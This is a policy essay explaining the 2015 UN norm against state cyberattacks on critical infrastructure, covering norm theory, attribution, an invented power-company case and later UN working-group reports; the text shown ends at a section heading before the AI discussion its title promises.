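# The UN norm against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and what its record shows about voluntary norms for AI

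## What is a voluntary norm between states, and why are digital attacks a hard case for one?

In 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a type of body that admits a limited number of states, recommended eleven norms for how states should behave when they use information and communications technology (ICT, the UN's term for what most people call "cyber"). Its members came from 20 governments. Under one of the norms in the *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), states should not use ICT to damage critical infrastructure or impair the service it gives the public. Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply essential services such as power, health care, water and fuel. There is no agreed international list of these systems, and each state decides which of its own count.

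The experts called the eleven norms voluntary and non-binding, so ignoring one does not in itself break a legal duty. Diplomats have argued ever since over whether non-binding norms are enough.

### Norms, treaties and customary law

Political scientists define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour. In their influential article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) stress the word "appropriate". A norm carries a judgement about what a state ought to do, so a breach brings disapproval as well as surprise. A voluntary norm between states is a shared expectation of this kind that creates no legal duty.

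A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. If one of them breaks it, the others have a legal claim and can demand reparation. Customary law can bind states that never signed an agreement. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require both a general practice among states and evidence that states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, not merely habit. A UN resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may contribute to the rule's development or serve as evidence that the rule exists.

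A 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice shows how strict this test is. The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. No state had used one in war for 50 years, but according to the court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), states were "profoundly divided" on whether this reflected a legal conviction, so the judges could not find one. They held by eleven votes to three that neither custom nor treaty contained a comprehensive and universal ban on the weapons as such. On the president's casting vote, they also held that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but left open the extreme case of a state fighting for its survival.

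The ICT norms belong to neither category of law. The experts of 2015 wrote that norms do not limit or prohibit action that international law otherwise allows. Their stated purpose is to express what the international community expects and to give states a standard for assessing one another's activities and intentions. Another United Nations expert group added in 2021 that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other".

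This separation was new in 2015. A history of the negotiations written for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026), shows that the previous GGE had discussed norms as deriving from existing law. The 2015 group made law a separate agenda item. Kastelic notes that diplomats still conflate norms and law. No state is on record as opposing the norms, but a minority doubts that voluntary norms can work and wants binding rules instead.

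### How a norm takes hold

A norm that no court enforces must get its force from something else. The most widely used account of how this happens is Finnemore and Sikkink's three-stage "life cycle", which they drew from earlier research on women's suffrage, the laws of war and other cases.

A norm begins with advocates, whom scholars call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned for armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders who regarded captured doctors as spoils of war. Advocates also need governments to take up the cause and an organisation to work through, which in Dunant's case became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

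Once enough governments have adopted a norm, adoption speeds up in what is called a "cascade". The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm, though nobody can predict it exactly. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. The change took only months for anti-personnel land mines. About 60 states supported a ban in May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are critical to achieving its purpose. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because both produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not.

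In the last stage, which many proposed norms never reach, states follow the norm out of habit. Officials stop debating whether to comply, much as few people now debate whether women should vote.

The 2015 norms fit the model awkwardly. The General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote, so by a simple count of states the norms passed the one-third mark within months of being drafted. But governments did not have to change or give up anything to endorse them, whereas the suffrage countries had changed their electoral laws and the mine producers had given up a weapon they owned. The number of endorsements is therefore a poor measure of how far states have accepted the ICT norms, and a better one is what states do when they have a reason to break them.

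During a cascade, states bring others into line through praise, censure and sometimes sanctions, so someone has to notice violations. The Red Cross, for example, collected and publicised information about breaches of the Geneva Convention. Under the theory, a norm can exist even where states break it, and one sign that it does is that governments feel obliged to explain themselves. When the United States justified its continued use of land mines in South Korea, Finnemore and Sikkink took this as evidence that it recognised the emerging norm, since otherwise it would have had no need to justify itself.

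### The nuclear taboo

A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable, rather than as an option with consequences. The usual example is the non-use of nuclear weapons since 1945. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, argues that a belief that first use is wrong has helped to restrain governments, alongside deterrence, and that anti-nuclear campaigners and states without the weapons built up this belief despite long resistance from the United States. A treaty now bans nuclear weapons outright and has 75 parties, according to nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026), but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The taboo's strength is open to dispute. In the survey experiment *Atomic Aversion*, Americans showed only a weak aversion to nuclear use and judged it largely by its military usefulness. But a breach would be obvious, since it would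 cross what Tannenwald calls a "bright line" between use and non-use. Instruments on other continents would register a nuclear explosion over a city, and only a handful of governments could have caused it.

### What an intruder can do to a power company

Digital operations have no line that clear. In an invented example, Eastmere Power supplies electricity to a city of 400,000 people. Its staff read email and send bills on an ordinary office network. Separate computers open and close the circuit breakers in its substations. Engineers call computers that control physical equipment, such as breakers and valves, operational technology.

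Companies like Eastmere used to keep operational technology physically separate from the office network and the internet. Kastelic's *International Cooperation to Mitigate Cyber Operations against Critical Infrastructure*, citing industry sources, reports that the two are now less separate and that many older control devices lack basic protections such as encryption and strong passwords. Microsoft estimated in 2020 that 71% of industrial control systems ran versions of Windows that no longer received regular security updates.

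Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses a fake invoice to steal an Eastmere engineer's password, then copies the company's contracts and network diagrams. This is spying. Eastmere has lost secrets, but the city still has power. States have spied on each other for centuries, and no general treaty forbids it in peacetime.

The service may then decide to stay. It creates an extra administrator account, checks that it can reach the breaker controls from there, and leaves the city's power on. It has now moved to pre-positioning, which means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system to be able to disrupt it later.

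One winter evening, during a crisis between the two countries, the service uses the account to open the breakers, and the city loses power. Eastmere's crews drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. The attack counts as disruption, since power is back by midnight and no equipment is broken.

Destruction leaves damage that outlasts the attack. The service could release a wiper, malicious software that erases data or disables computers, across Eastmere's control room, and the company would have to rebuild its systems before it could run the grid normally again. Or it could attack the machinery itself, such as by reconnecting a generator out of step with the grid, which can wreck the generator. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers disclosed in 2010, showed that software can break machines. It changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran until some failed,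 while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged a role.

Criminals also make attacks harder to interpret. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment. A gang might use it on Eastmere's billing system with no thought of the power supply, but the company might still shut down part of its network as a precaution, which could affect customers. A state can also add a ransom note to a wiper, so Eastmere's staff may spend the first days treating sabotage as extortion.

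For a norm against damaging infrastructure, the hardest line to draw is between spying and pre-positioning, which means gaining access now for a possible attack later. Both can begin with the same stolen password, and the network diagrams an analyst would use to understand Eastmere's business would also help a saboteur plan a blackout. If the company finds the extra administrator account, it learns that someone got in, and perhaps what they touched, but not why. The purpose depends on a foreign agency's plans, which Eastmere can't see and which may change. Kastelic cites the International Committee of the Red Cross on how hard it is to judge, after an intrusion, how far the attackers got or whether they left "backdoors" for future use.

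The capability is also hard to see from outside. An inspector can count missile silos, but an attack on Eastmere needs only some code, knowledge of its network and a working way in, all of which would fit on a laptop. Much of the code is dual-use, meaning that it also has ordinary civilian uses. Eastmere might, for example, hire security testers to run similar tools against its own network. A state also cannot easily show that it holds such a weapon, as it might by parading a missile, because Eastmere would then look for the intruder and close the way in.

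### Who did it?

Even a citywide blackout does not prove an attack. In November 2006, the failure of one element of the German grid cut power to about 15 million households across 20 countries, and Kastelic records no cyber operation as a cause. Eastmere's engineers would first have to rule out a fault, a storm or a colleague's mistake.

If they do find an intruder, the next step is attribution, which means establishing, and sometimes publicly stating, who carried out the operation. Investigators compare the malicious code with earlier samples, trace the servers that controlled it and ask who stood to gain. A government may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages, but publishing it could show the other side how it gathers intelligence. A government can therefore be certain who was responsible without saying so publicly.

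UN experts have acknowledged from the start that cyberattacks are hard to attribute. The 2015 group listed this difficulty among the things that increase risk, and the 2021 group called attribution "a complex undertaking". The 2021 group advised victims to weigh the technical details, the scale and effects of an incident, its wider context and the results of consulting the other states involved. It also cautioned that an attack from a country's territory or infrastructure does not by itself make that country responsible. This is sensible because intruders routinely work through hijacked computers in third countries, but it also helps a guilty government deny responsibility when an attack is traced to its territory.

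Deniability is a state's ability to disown an operation because outsiders cannot prove its role or will not make it public. A government can increase it by hiring contractors, tolerating a criminal group that shares its aims, or copying another country's methods. Deniability has limits, since investigators do identify culprits, sometimes in detail, though often long after the event.

Deniability weakens both the pressure to follow a norm and the evidence that states accept it. A government that openly lays mines has to give reasons, and its reasons show what standard it accepts. If it secretly blacks out a city, it can deny involvement instead. Outsiders cannot tell whether it lies because it knows others would condemn the act, which would mean the norm has some influence on it, or only because it fears retaliation.

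A period without reported attacks is also hard to interpret. The security company Kaspersky told Kastelic that most cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure never become public, sometimes because operators ask for silence or local law forbids disclosure. Published figures can also show different trends. IBM counted more incidents affecting industrial control systems and operational technology in 2019 than in the previous three years combined, while Kaspersky's data showed the share of industrial control computers under attack falling from the second half of that year. The companies measured different things, so both may be right, but neither set of figures can show whether a state that could have attacked Eastmere chose not to.

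States enforce a voluntary norm mainly through disapproval, so they need to see the violation and know which state to hold responsible. A nuclear attack and the state behind it would be hard to miss. With digital attacks, other states cannot see the capability and the attacker can deny the act, so it is unclear whether a norm against them can hold.

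## What did states agree in 2015 not to do?

The UN took several attempts to reach the 2015 norms. According to a fact sheet by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the first expert group on information and communications technology and international security could not agree on a report. A second group, from 15 states, agreed on one in 2010, but it recommended only "further dialogue" on norms that might protect critical infrastructure.

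In 2013 a third group of United Nations experts, again from 15 states, concluded that international law applies to states' use of ICTs. It added that states must not use proxies, meaning groups that act on their behalf, to commit internationally wrongful acts, and should try to stop non-state actors from using their territory for "unlawful use of ICTs". The group did not propose a norm against attacking critical infrastructure.

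That norm came from the fourth group, which met four times between July 2014 and June 2015. Its 20 members included China, Russia and the United States, along with Brazil, France, Israel, Kenya, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. Its negotiators included Andrey Krutskikh of Russia, who had chaired the 2010 group, and Michele Markoff of the United States, who had sat on it.

Much of the language on infrastructure came from the United States. In May 2015 Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, gave a US Senate subcommittee four norms that the department wanted states to follow in peacetime (Painter 2015, *Testimony of Christopher M. E. Painter*). States should not damage critical infrastructure, should not obstruct emergency response teams, should help one another investigate cybercrime, and should not steal trade secrets to benefit their own companies. Painter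 said the United States had proposed several of these to the expert group. The group's final list covers the first three in some form but omits commercial theft.

An expert group can only make recommendations, so the next step was the General Assembly. Russia introduced a draft resolution on behalf of 25 states, including China, North Korea, Syria and the United States, according to the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015). Dozens of other states then joined as sponsors. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 23 December 2015, as resolution 70/237, according to United Nations voting data. It calls on all member states "to be guided in their use of" ICT by the experts' report. In *Submission of Australia's independent expert*, Weaver (2020), who was Australia's expert in a later group, treats this as agreement by every UN member.

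### The eleven norms

Diplomats call the norms by their letters in paragraph 13 of the 2015 United Nations report.

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| A | Cooperate to make ICT more secure and to prevent harmful practices |
| B | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including its context, its consequences and the difficulty of attribution |
| C | Not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICT |
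| D | Consider how best to cooperate against terrorist and criminal use of ICT |
| E | Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression |
| F | Not damage critical infrastructure or impair its service to the public |
| G | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| H | Respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure |
| I | Keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy and try to stop malicious tools from spreading |
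| J | Encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share the remedies |
| K | Not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own teams to attack others |

Only norms C, F and K contain the words "should not". The other eight ask for cooperation, protection or care.

### Norm F, phrase by phrase

The table gives a much shortened version of norm F. Under the full text, a state should not "conduct or knowingly support" ICT activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise "impairs the use and operation" of that infrastructure to serve the public. Each qualifier leaves some conduct outside the norm.

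The norm says states should not "conduct or knowingly support" such attacks, so a state breaches it if its own agencies carry out an attack or if it knowingly backs someone else's. Weaver reads the second part as barring states from using proxies to get around the norm. The experts did not define "support". Paying a group of hackers or giving them a list of targets would surely qualify. Declining to arrest them is a harder case, and a government can always claim that it did not know what they were doing.

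The broadest exception is the phrase **"contrary to its obligations under international law."** Painter's version of the norm was otherwise almost identical but lacked these words. The United States had presented its norms as voluntary self-restraint, partly because states can use cyber tools in ways that fall short of the use of force. Under that version, a state might refrain even from attacks that the law permits. Under the final wording, an attack on infrastructure breaches norm F only if it also breaks international law. According to Weaver, this means the act must be attributable to the state under international law and must violate one of that state's legal obligations.

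The experts listed some relevant obligations, including respect for sovereignty, non-intervention in other states' internal affairs, and the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force. They did not settle how serious an interference with a foreign network must be to violate sovereignty. A state that causes a brief or minor outage can therefore argue that it broke no law and so did not breach the norm.

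Removing the phrase would not have closed this gap, because paragraph 10 of the report exempts otherwise lawful conduct from all eleven norms. Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, thought norm F added little to the law, since the UN Charter already prohibits the use of force. That is a fair objection for the most destructive attacks, but a blackout may violate another country's sovereignty without amounting to force, and norm F applies there too. It also singles out infrastructure as something states should take particular care to leave alone, which gives other governments a common standard to cite when they object.

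The word **"intentionally"** excludes accidental damage. A spy who crashes a control server by mistake while copying files has not intentionally damaged it. Likewise, a state that meant to hit only its target has not intentionally damaged the other systems its malware spreads to. It is unclear whether "intentionally" applies to "impairs" as well as to "damages". If it doesn't, an unlawful operation that interrupts a public service by accident still breaches the norm. If it does, the attacker can plead a mistake for both damage and impairment.

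The norm covers activity that "damages" or "impairs" critical infrastructure, and having both verbs makes it broader. Opening circuit breakers for an evening may break nothing, but it impairs the electricity supply. Wrecking a spare generator damages the infrastructure, even if no customer notices. Both verbs describe effects, so the norm doesn't cover copying a power company's network diagrams, or gaining access to its breakers and leaving them alone. It also doesn't mention threats to cause damage.

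States define **"critical infrastructure"** differently. Grigsby counted sixteen sectors in the United States, thirteen in Japan, ten in Canada and nine in Germany. The American "commercial facilities" sector even includes casinos, campgrounds and film studios, according to Just Security's *“International Cyber Stability” and the UN Group of Governmental Experts*. By that definition, North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures was an attack on critical infrastructure, which would surprise many other governments. The 2015 experts suggested that states tell each other which categories they consider critical, but this too was voluntary. An attacker may not know that a target is on the victim's list, or may pretend not to.

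The phrase **"services to the public"** follows "impairs", so on the most natural reading it does not limit "damages". The United States counts its defence industry as critical infrastructure. Taking a missile factory's computers offline for a day would impair that infrastructure but not interrupt any service to the public, so it would probably fall outside the norm. Destroying the factory's machines would count as damage.

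### The supporting norms

Norm F covers attacks that a state carries out or knowingly supports. Norms C, G, H and K cover where an attack comes from, how well the victim has prepared, and who helps to stop it.

Under **Norm C**, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with ICT. Weaver takes this to mean that a government that knows of such an act should take reasonable steps to end it, but does not have to monitor every network in the country. Other states should also expect less of a poor state than of a rich one. Once another government has notified a state of the problem, that state can no longer easily claim ignorance.

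The weakness of norm C is the term "internationally wrongful act", which in law means a state's breach of an international obligation. If a criminal gang attacks a foreign hospital for money with no state behind it, that is a crime but not an internationally wrongful act. Weaver accepts this reading, which leaves ordinary cybercrime outside norm C. The 2013 experts had used the wider phrase "unlawful use". The 2015 report is not quite consistent, because in its section on law the United Nations group wrote that states should seek to keep non-state actors from using their territory "to commit such acts", as though private groups could commit internationally wrongful acts on their own.

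Under **Norm G**, states should protect their own critical infrastructure. For guidance, it cites General Assembly resolution 58/199, whose recommendations include emergency warning networks, training exercises and help in tracing attacks. The 2015 group acknowledged that developing countries might not manage all of this until they had the means.

Under **Norm H**, states should respond to appropriate requests for assistance from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack. If the attack comes from their own territory, they should also respond to requests to reduce the harm. Kastelic takes this to mean that they should use reasonable measures to end the operation or limit the spread of its malicious code. Assistance can be any help that lessens the consequences of an attack.

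Unlike norm C, norm H applies whoever the attacker is. It refers to "malicious ICT acts", which criminals can commit as well as states. Grigsby considered the expectation that states respond to requests one of the report's real advances, though it may seem trivial. Requests from one country's response team to another's could go unanswered for days while the attack continued, and some of the contact points in a round-the-clock network set up by the G8 countries did not answer the phone. Norm H also has weaknesses, since the experts did not define an "appropriate" request and a refusal arguably counts as a response.

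**Norm K** protects the computer emergency response teams that help contain attacks and restore systems. A state should not harm the information systems of another country's authorised teams, or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad. Dunant sought similar protection for army medics. Norm K is simpler than norm F because it lacks the phrase about international law, although paragraph 10 still applies, and because a response team is easier to identify than critical infrastructure.

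### Four invented cases

Eastmere Power, the invented electricity company, can show how the wording works in practice.

**A peacetime blackout.** During a diplomatic crisis, a foreign intelligence service opens Eastmere's circuit breakers to press the government into a concession. The city has no power for five hours.

This clearly breaks norm F. The service is part of a state, it acted on purpose, and it interrupted a supply that almost any government would call critical. Coercing another state this way violates the principle of non-intervention, which meets the legal condition. If the service had disabled the national response team to slow the repairs, it would also have broken norm K.

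The attacker's best defence is to deny responsibility, and it can cite the report when it does. The experts noted that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". According to Grigsby, Russia had asked for that passage at the last minute.

**A dormant implant.** The same service gains control of the breakers and leaves a hidden program so that it can return, but does nothing more. Eastmere's engineers find the program two years later.

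Norm F does not cover this break-in. The intrusion may have violated Eastmere's sovereignty, but norm F also requires damage or impairment, and the power stayed on. Eastmere's government could argue that altering the company's computers was damage, or that having to shut down systems to clean them was impairment. The first argument stretches the meaning of "damage", and the shutdown in the second happened only because the break-in was discovered, which the intruder had tried to avoid. The aim of norm I, under which states should seek to prevent "harmful hidden functions", fits this case better, but the experts wrote it mainly with the supply chain in mind. Governments have since found real implants of this kind, and they disagree about how to classify them.

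A ransomware gang in a neighbouring country locks Eastmere's computers and demands payment. The company has to cut power to several districts while it restores its control room. The neighbouring government knows who the criminals are but leaves them alone as long as they attack only foreigners.

The neighbour arguably broke norm F, but it gave the gang no money, tools or orders. On Weaver's reading, the attack would have to be attributable to the neighbour as a state, which usually requires direction or control. Eastmere's government could reply that knowingly shielding the gang from arrest is a form of support. Norm C raises the same difficulty, because the gang's crime may not be an internationally wrongful act. Eastmere's government has a stronger complaint under norm H. It can ask the neighbour to stop the attack, and if the neighbour ignores an appropriate request, it has failed to meet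 norm H, whatever its relationship with the gang.

Eastmere's country is now at war. The enemy uses malicious software to shut down a substation that supplies power to both an army base and half the city.

A wartime cyberattack on a substation that supplies a military base arguably breaks norm F, but whether it does depends almost entirely on the law of armed conflict. Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack only military targets. A substation can become one if it contributes effectively to military action and disabling it offers a definite military advantage. Under the principle of proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. If the attack passes these tests, it is lawful and norm F does not apply. If the base has its own generators, the attacker gains little from the outage while hospitals and water pumps lose mains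 power, and the attack may well be unlawful. It would then also breach norm F, but breaking the law would be more serious.

In 2015 states also disputed how the law applied to cyber operations in wartime. The United States had proposed its infrastructure norm for peacetime, and Lawfare's *Secretary Of State John Kerry On "An Open and Secure Internet"* quotes Kerry offering such principles for "time of peace". Norm F as adopted has no such limit. For wartime, the experts only "noted" the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable". Just Security (2015) found this far from a clear acknowledgement that the law of armed conflict governs cyber operations. Grigsby reports that China had blocked any mention of that law in the previous group, on the grounds that it would legitimise armed conflict in cyberspace.

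### Was the vague wording worth it?

The main argument for the wording is that rivals accepted it. The group included China, Russia and the United States, as well as Brazil and Germany, which were angry about reported American spying. Just Security called it a significant diplomatic victory that such states agreed on anything, especially an American proposal. Agreement was not guaranteed, because the first expert group had failed. UNIDIR's *Report of the International Security Cyber Issues Workshop Series* describes complex negotiations in these groups over questions as basic as whether cyberattacks can ever be legitimate. James Lewis, who advised the 2015 group, described its section on international law as "workaround language".

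Loose wording also let governments with different aims support the same text. The United States could point to the norms it had wanted, while Krutskikh presented them as a step towards the new international law that Russia had long sought. Another reason not to list the infrastructure that states should leave alone is that, as Weaver explains, some governments fear a list would seem to condone attacks on anything missing from it. She suggests naming examples, such as health care, and stating plainly that they are only examples.

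However, the vagueness gives the accused state an argument in three of the four Eastmere cases. Just Security warned of dangerous confusion and urged the experts to agree on an international definition of critical infrastructure, but they did not. Grigsby doubted that the norm clarified much, because some countries' lists of critical infrastructure are so broad that almost any disruptive attack would hit something on them. The norm gives infrastructure no special protection if it covers every serious attack.

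However, a definition would have helped least where the norm is weakest. Everyone agrees that Eastmere's grid is critical. The doubts in the last three cases are about whether hidden access counts as damage, whether tolerance counts as support, and whether the strike was lawful. Settling these questions would have required governments to give up options that some wanted to keep, such as preparing attacks in advance, so insisting on clear answers might well have prevented the group from reaching consensus. A later expert group added guidance on the norms in 2021 but left their wording unchanged.

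People often leave out the qualifiers when they discuss the norms publicly. CCDCOE's *States Should Not Attack Critical Infrastructure, National Emergency Response Teams*, a notice from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, says the experts recommended norms that "prohibit attacking critical infrastructure". That version is easier to remember, which may help a norm that relies on disapproval. But an accused government can cite the full text and ask its accusers to show which law it broke.

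## What have later UN groups added to the norms?

No UN body has changed the wording of the eleven norms since 2015. Later groups have explained the norms, repeated them and set up some related practical arrangements. The General Assembly resolution that endorsed the norms also set up a fifth expert group, but that group never agreed on a report. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021) counts six expert groups since 2003 but only three agreed reports, the latest from 2015.

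In 2018 the General Assembly set up another GGE, with experts from 25 states, and, alongside it, an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) that any UN member could join. A second OEWG and a permanent forum followed.

| Body | Who could take part | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth GGE | A limited number of states | Nothing, for lack of agreement |
| First OEWG, 2019–2021 | All UN members | A restatement of norm F, with health care singled out for protection |
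| Sixth GGE, 2019–2021 | 25 states | Guidance on each norm |
| Second OEWG, 2021–2025 | All UN members | A directory of contact points and a draft checklist |
| Global Mechanism, from 2026 | All UN members | A permanent place to continue the talks |

### The two reports of 2021

The first working group finished in March 2021, and its main contribution to norm F was to reaffirm it. States recommended, in nearly the same words as the 2015 experts, that no state should "conduct or knowingly support" unlawful ICT activity that damages or impairs critical infrastructure. Experts from only 20 governments had written the original, whereas the working group was open to every UN member and adopted its report by consensus. States also concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic had shown the importance of protecting health care under the norms.

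The sixth GGE reported two months later. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) contains the fullest official explanation of the norms. The experts' examples of infrastructure that norm F protects include health care and medical facilities, energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections. They added that the list does not condone attacks on anything missing from it, as some governments had feared a list might. Each state still decides what is critical in its own territory, but a government that disables a foreign hospital can now hardly claim it did not know that the norm covers hospitals.

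The guidance also says that governments that carry out cyber operations should have laws and policies to keep any operation that might affect another country's infrastructure consistent with norm F, and should subject it to "comprehensive review and oversight". If the foreign intelligence service in the Eastmere example followed this advice, its officers would need approval before they touched the circuit breakers. Internal review avoids the problem of attribution, because the reviewers know who is planning the attack, but outsiders cannot check that a review took place.

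The experts described a procedure for norms C and H. A victim should notify the state the attack comes from. That state should acknowledge the message, which does not mean accepting the accusation, and then take reasonable steps to investigate and end the activity. If it lacks the means, it can ask other states or private companies for help. The experts also suggested standard forms for requesting and offering assistance, so that those replying to a request would specify what help they can offer, when and on what terms.

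None of this relaxed the qualifiers in norm F. The experts did not explain what "knowingly support" covers, or whether an implant that does nothing counts as damage.

### A directory and an unfinished checklist

The second working group, chaired by Singapore's ambassador Burhan Gafoor, held eleven sessions between 2021 and July 2025. Its most practical product was a global directory of contact points, which opened on 9 May 2024. Each government can nominate officials for others to contact in an emergency. The UN Secretariat tests the contacts every six months, and the group also ran simulation exercises in March 2025. These checks address an old complaint about the G8's earlier network, in which some contact points had not answered the phone. Eastmere's government could use the directory to reach the right official in a neighbouring country within hours, if the neighbour had nominated one.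 Some states still had not done so when the group finished.

In 2023 states asked Gafoor to draft a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms. Kastelic records that Singapore, Malaysia, Australia and Ireland supported the draft, while Egypt, Russia and the United States had reservations and Cuba and Iran opposed it. In 2024 states "took note" of it, a diplomatic phrase that stops short of approval. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), they agreed only to keep discussing and updating it "with a view to its finalization", so it passed to the next forum unfinished.

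On infrastructure, the group's final report, from 2025, is in some ways weaker than its predecessors. The 2024 progress report named health, aviation, shipping, finance, energy and water as sectors of concern, but the final report mentions only "specific sectors". El Salvador objected to the deletion in a statement published in the UN General Assembly's *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). Health care remains a named example because states also reaffirmed the 2021 reports. The final report describes the harm that attacks on infrastructure cause, but puts the words "should not" in a footnote that quotes norm F.

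Several governments proposed new norms, including some on AI, but states did not agree on any of them.

The statements governments made when they adopted the report offer some evidence of how they regard the existing norms. The United States formally dissociated itself from four paragraphs because they mentioned gender or the UN's development goals. Cuba asked the group to note that states have no common understanding on whether ICT is neutral, an idea the report mentions. Governments were willing to challenge language they disliked, yet none of the statements rejects norm F. This is consistent with Kastelic's finding that no state explicitly opposed the norms during the group's five years. The lack of opposition does not show that governments intend to follow the norms, since a government that plans to break norm F secretly has no reason to denounce it.

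### Who decides whether a state has broken norm F?

Even after the later reports, a victim complaining of a breach of norm F has no official test to apply, no institution to rule on the complaint and no penalty to ask for.

Cuba, China and Pakistan suggested an impartial international body to attribute cyberattacks. Other governments, including the United States, Germany, France and Switzerland, stressed that attribution is a sovereign decision or explained how they attribute attacks themselves. The final report leaves out the whole discussion. An international body could help a country without a strong intelligence service, but it would need evidence that governments prefer to keep secret. A suspected attacker could also delay matters by insisting that nobody accuse it until the body had ruled.

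The working groups could not rule on accusations themselves, because they decided by consensus and an accused state could have blocked any finding against it.

States also made little progress on international law, which matters because norm F applies only to conduct that violates it. In one helpful passage of the final report, states note that a cyber operation short of force may still violate another state's sovereignty or the ban on intervention. Eastmere's government could quote this after a five-hour blackout. But states qualified the passage with "depending on the circumstances", so it does not settle how serious an interference must be to count as a violation.

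El Salvador regretted that a sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force was cut from the draft. El Salvador, Egypt and Brazil had also wanted the next forum to have a separate group on international law, but the final report did not create one. Until states agree on what international law prohibits, they will also disagree about the scope of norm F.

### A treaty or better compliance?

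Delegations spoke about norms more than 800 times in the second working group, most often about whether to write new rules or carry out the existing ones.

Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua argued that purely voluntary norms cannot keep the peace. Russia added that such norms benefit only states with more advanced technology. Cuba and Iran argued that the 2015 expert group that produced the norms was too small to represent all states, and that new norms would give other states a chance to shape the list. Some of these governments also consider the 2015 text too old for technology that changes so quickly.

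Several of them see a treaty as the remedy. Russia proposed an outline of a UN convention on information security, with Belarus, Cuba, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Iran and Pakistan also favoured a binding agreement. Cuba said in 2025 that legal obligations would close gaps in the law and clarify what every state must do.

Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States replied that the real problem is that states do not comply with what they have already accepted. Israel saw no need yet for a binding instrument and wanted states to agree on how existing law applies before they write anything new. Switzerland also wanted states to carry out the existing framework first.

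South Africa, Egypt, Brazil and Singapore thought that states could do both at once, and the group officially took this view in its reports. The argument continued, however, and when the group adopted its final report, eleven states, including China, Iran and Russia, issued a joint statement regretting that the text favoured existing voluntary norms over new and binding ones. Which states are on each side varies by norm. For example, Iran, the Netherlands and the European Union regard the duty behind norm C as a legal one, while Israel and Portugal treat it as voluntary.

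The complaint about the small expert group was reasonable in 2015 but is harder to sustain now, because the full UN membership restated norm F in 2021 and reaffirmed all eleven norms in 2025. Cuba and Iran both joined the 2025 consensus, though they can still reply that endorsing a finished text is different from helping to write it. Open meetings also do not guarantee equal influence. According to Kastelic's figures, only 35 states and the European Union spoke on norms ten times or more during the second working group.

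A more serious weakness in the case for a treaty is that norm F covers only unlawful conduct. Any state that breaches it has already broken a binding obligation, and could ignore a treaty too. Nor would a treaty by itself identify the attacker. It could add something by going further than norm F, perhaps by prohibiting hidden access to power grids or creating an independent investigator, but governments would then have to settle the questions that the 2015 experts left open.

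Russia cites the new UN Convention against Cybercrime as evidence that existing law was not enough. The convention shows that states can still negotiate a treaty on digital matters. But it mainly covers prosecuting criminals and helping foreign police, which governments accept more easily than limits on their own intelligence services.

Some supporters of a treaty also hold views that would weaken norm F. In its 2025 statement, Russia called the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing international law to ICT unacceptable. A cyberattack cannot violate a legal rule that does not apply to it, so norm F covers less when fewer rules apply. Cuba and Nicaragua resist applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace because they fear that it would imply acceptance of war there. Without that law, norm F would cover few wartime attacks.

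The argument about compliance is convincing for the clearest cases, because nobody needs a better text to know that a deliberate peacetime blackout is wrong. It is less convincing where the text is unclear, as with the dormant implant in Eastmere's network, because a government cannot comply with a standard whose meaning is in dispute.

It is also hard to know which states are failing to comply. Ukraine, Poland and the United States cited cyber operations in armed conflicts as examples of states ignoring the norms, but so did Russia and China. States have no agreed way to examine such claims, so each government can accuse its rivals and consider itself compliant.

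The tools that states discussed for improving compliance would not settle this. Governments use the first working group's voluntary survey, for example, to assess their own efforts. It can help a ministry see that it lacks an emergency response team, but a government is unlikely to use it to report an attack it carried out. Russia and Iran, which consider the existing norms inadequate, opposed even these modest tools, and the United States, which wants better compliance, had reservations about the checklist.

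Kastelic suggests that states discuss voluntary norms separately from binding rules, and move binding rules to the international law part of the agenda. That would at least make it clearer whether a speaker is asking states to keep a voluntary commitment or to accept a new legal duty.

### The Global Mechanism

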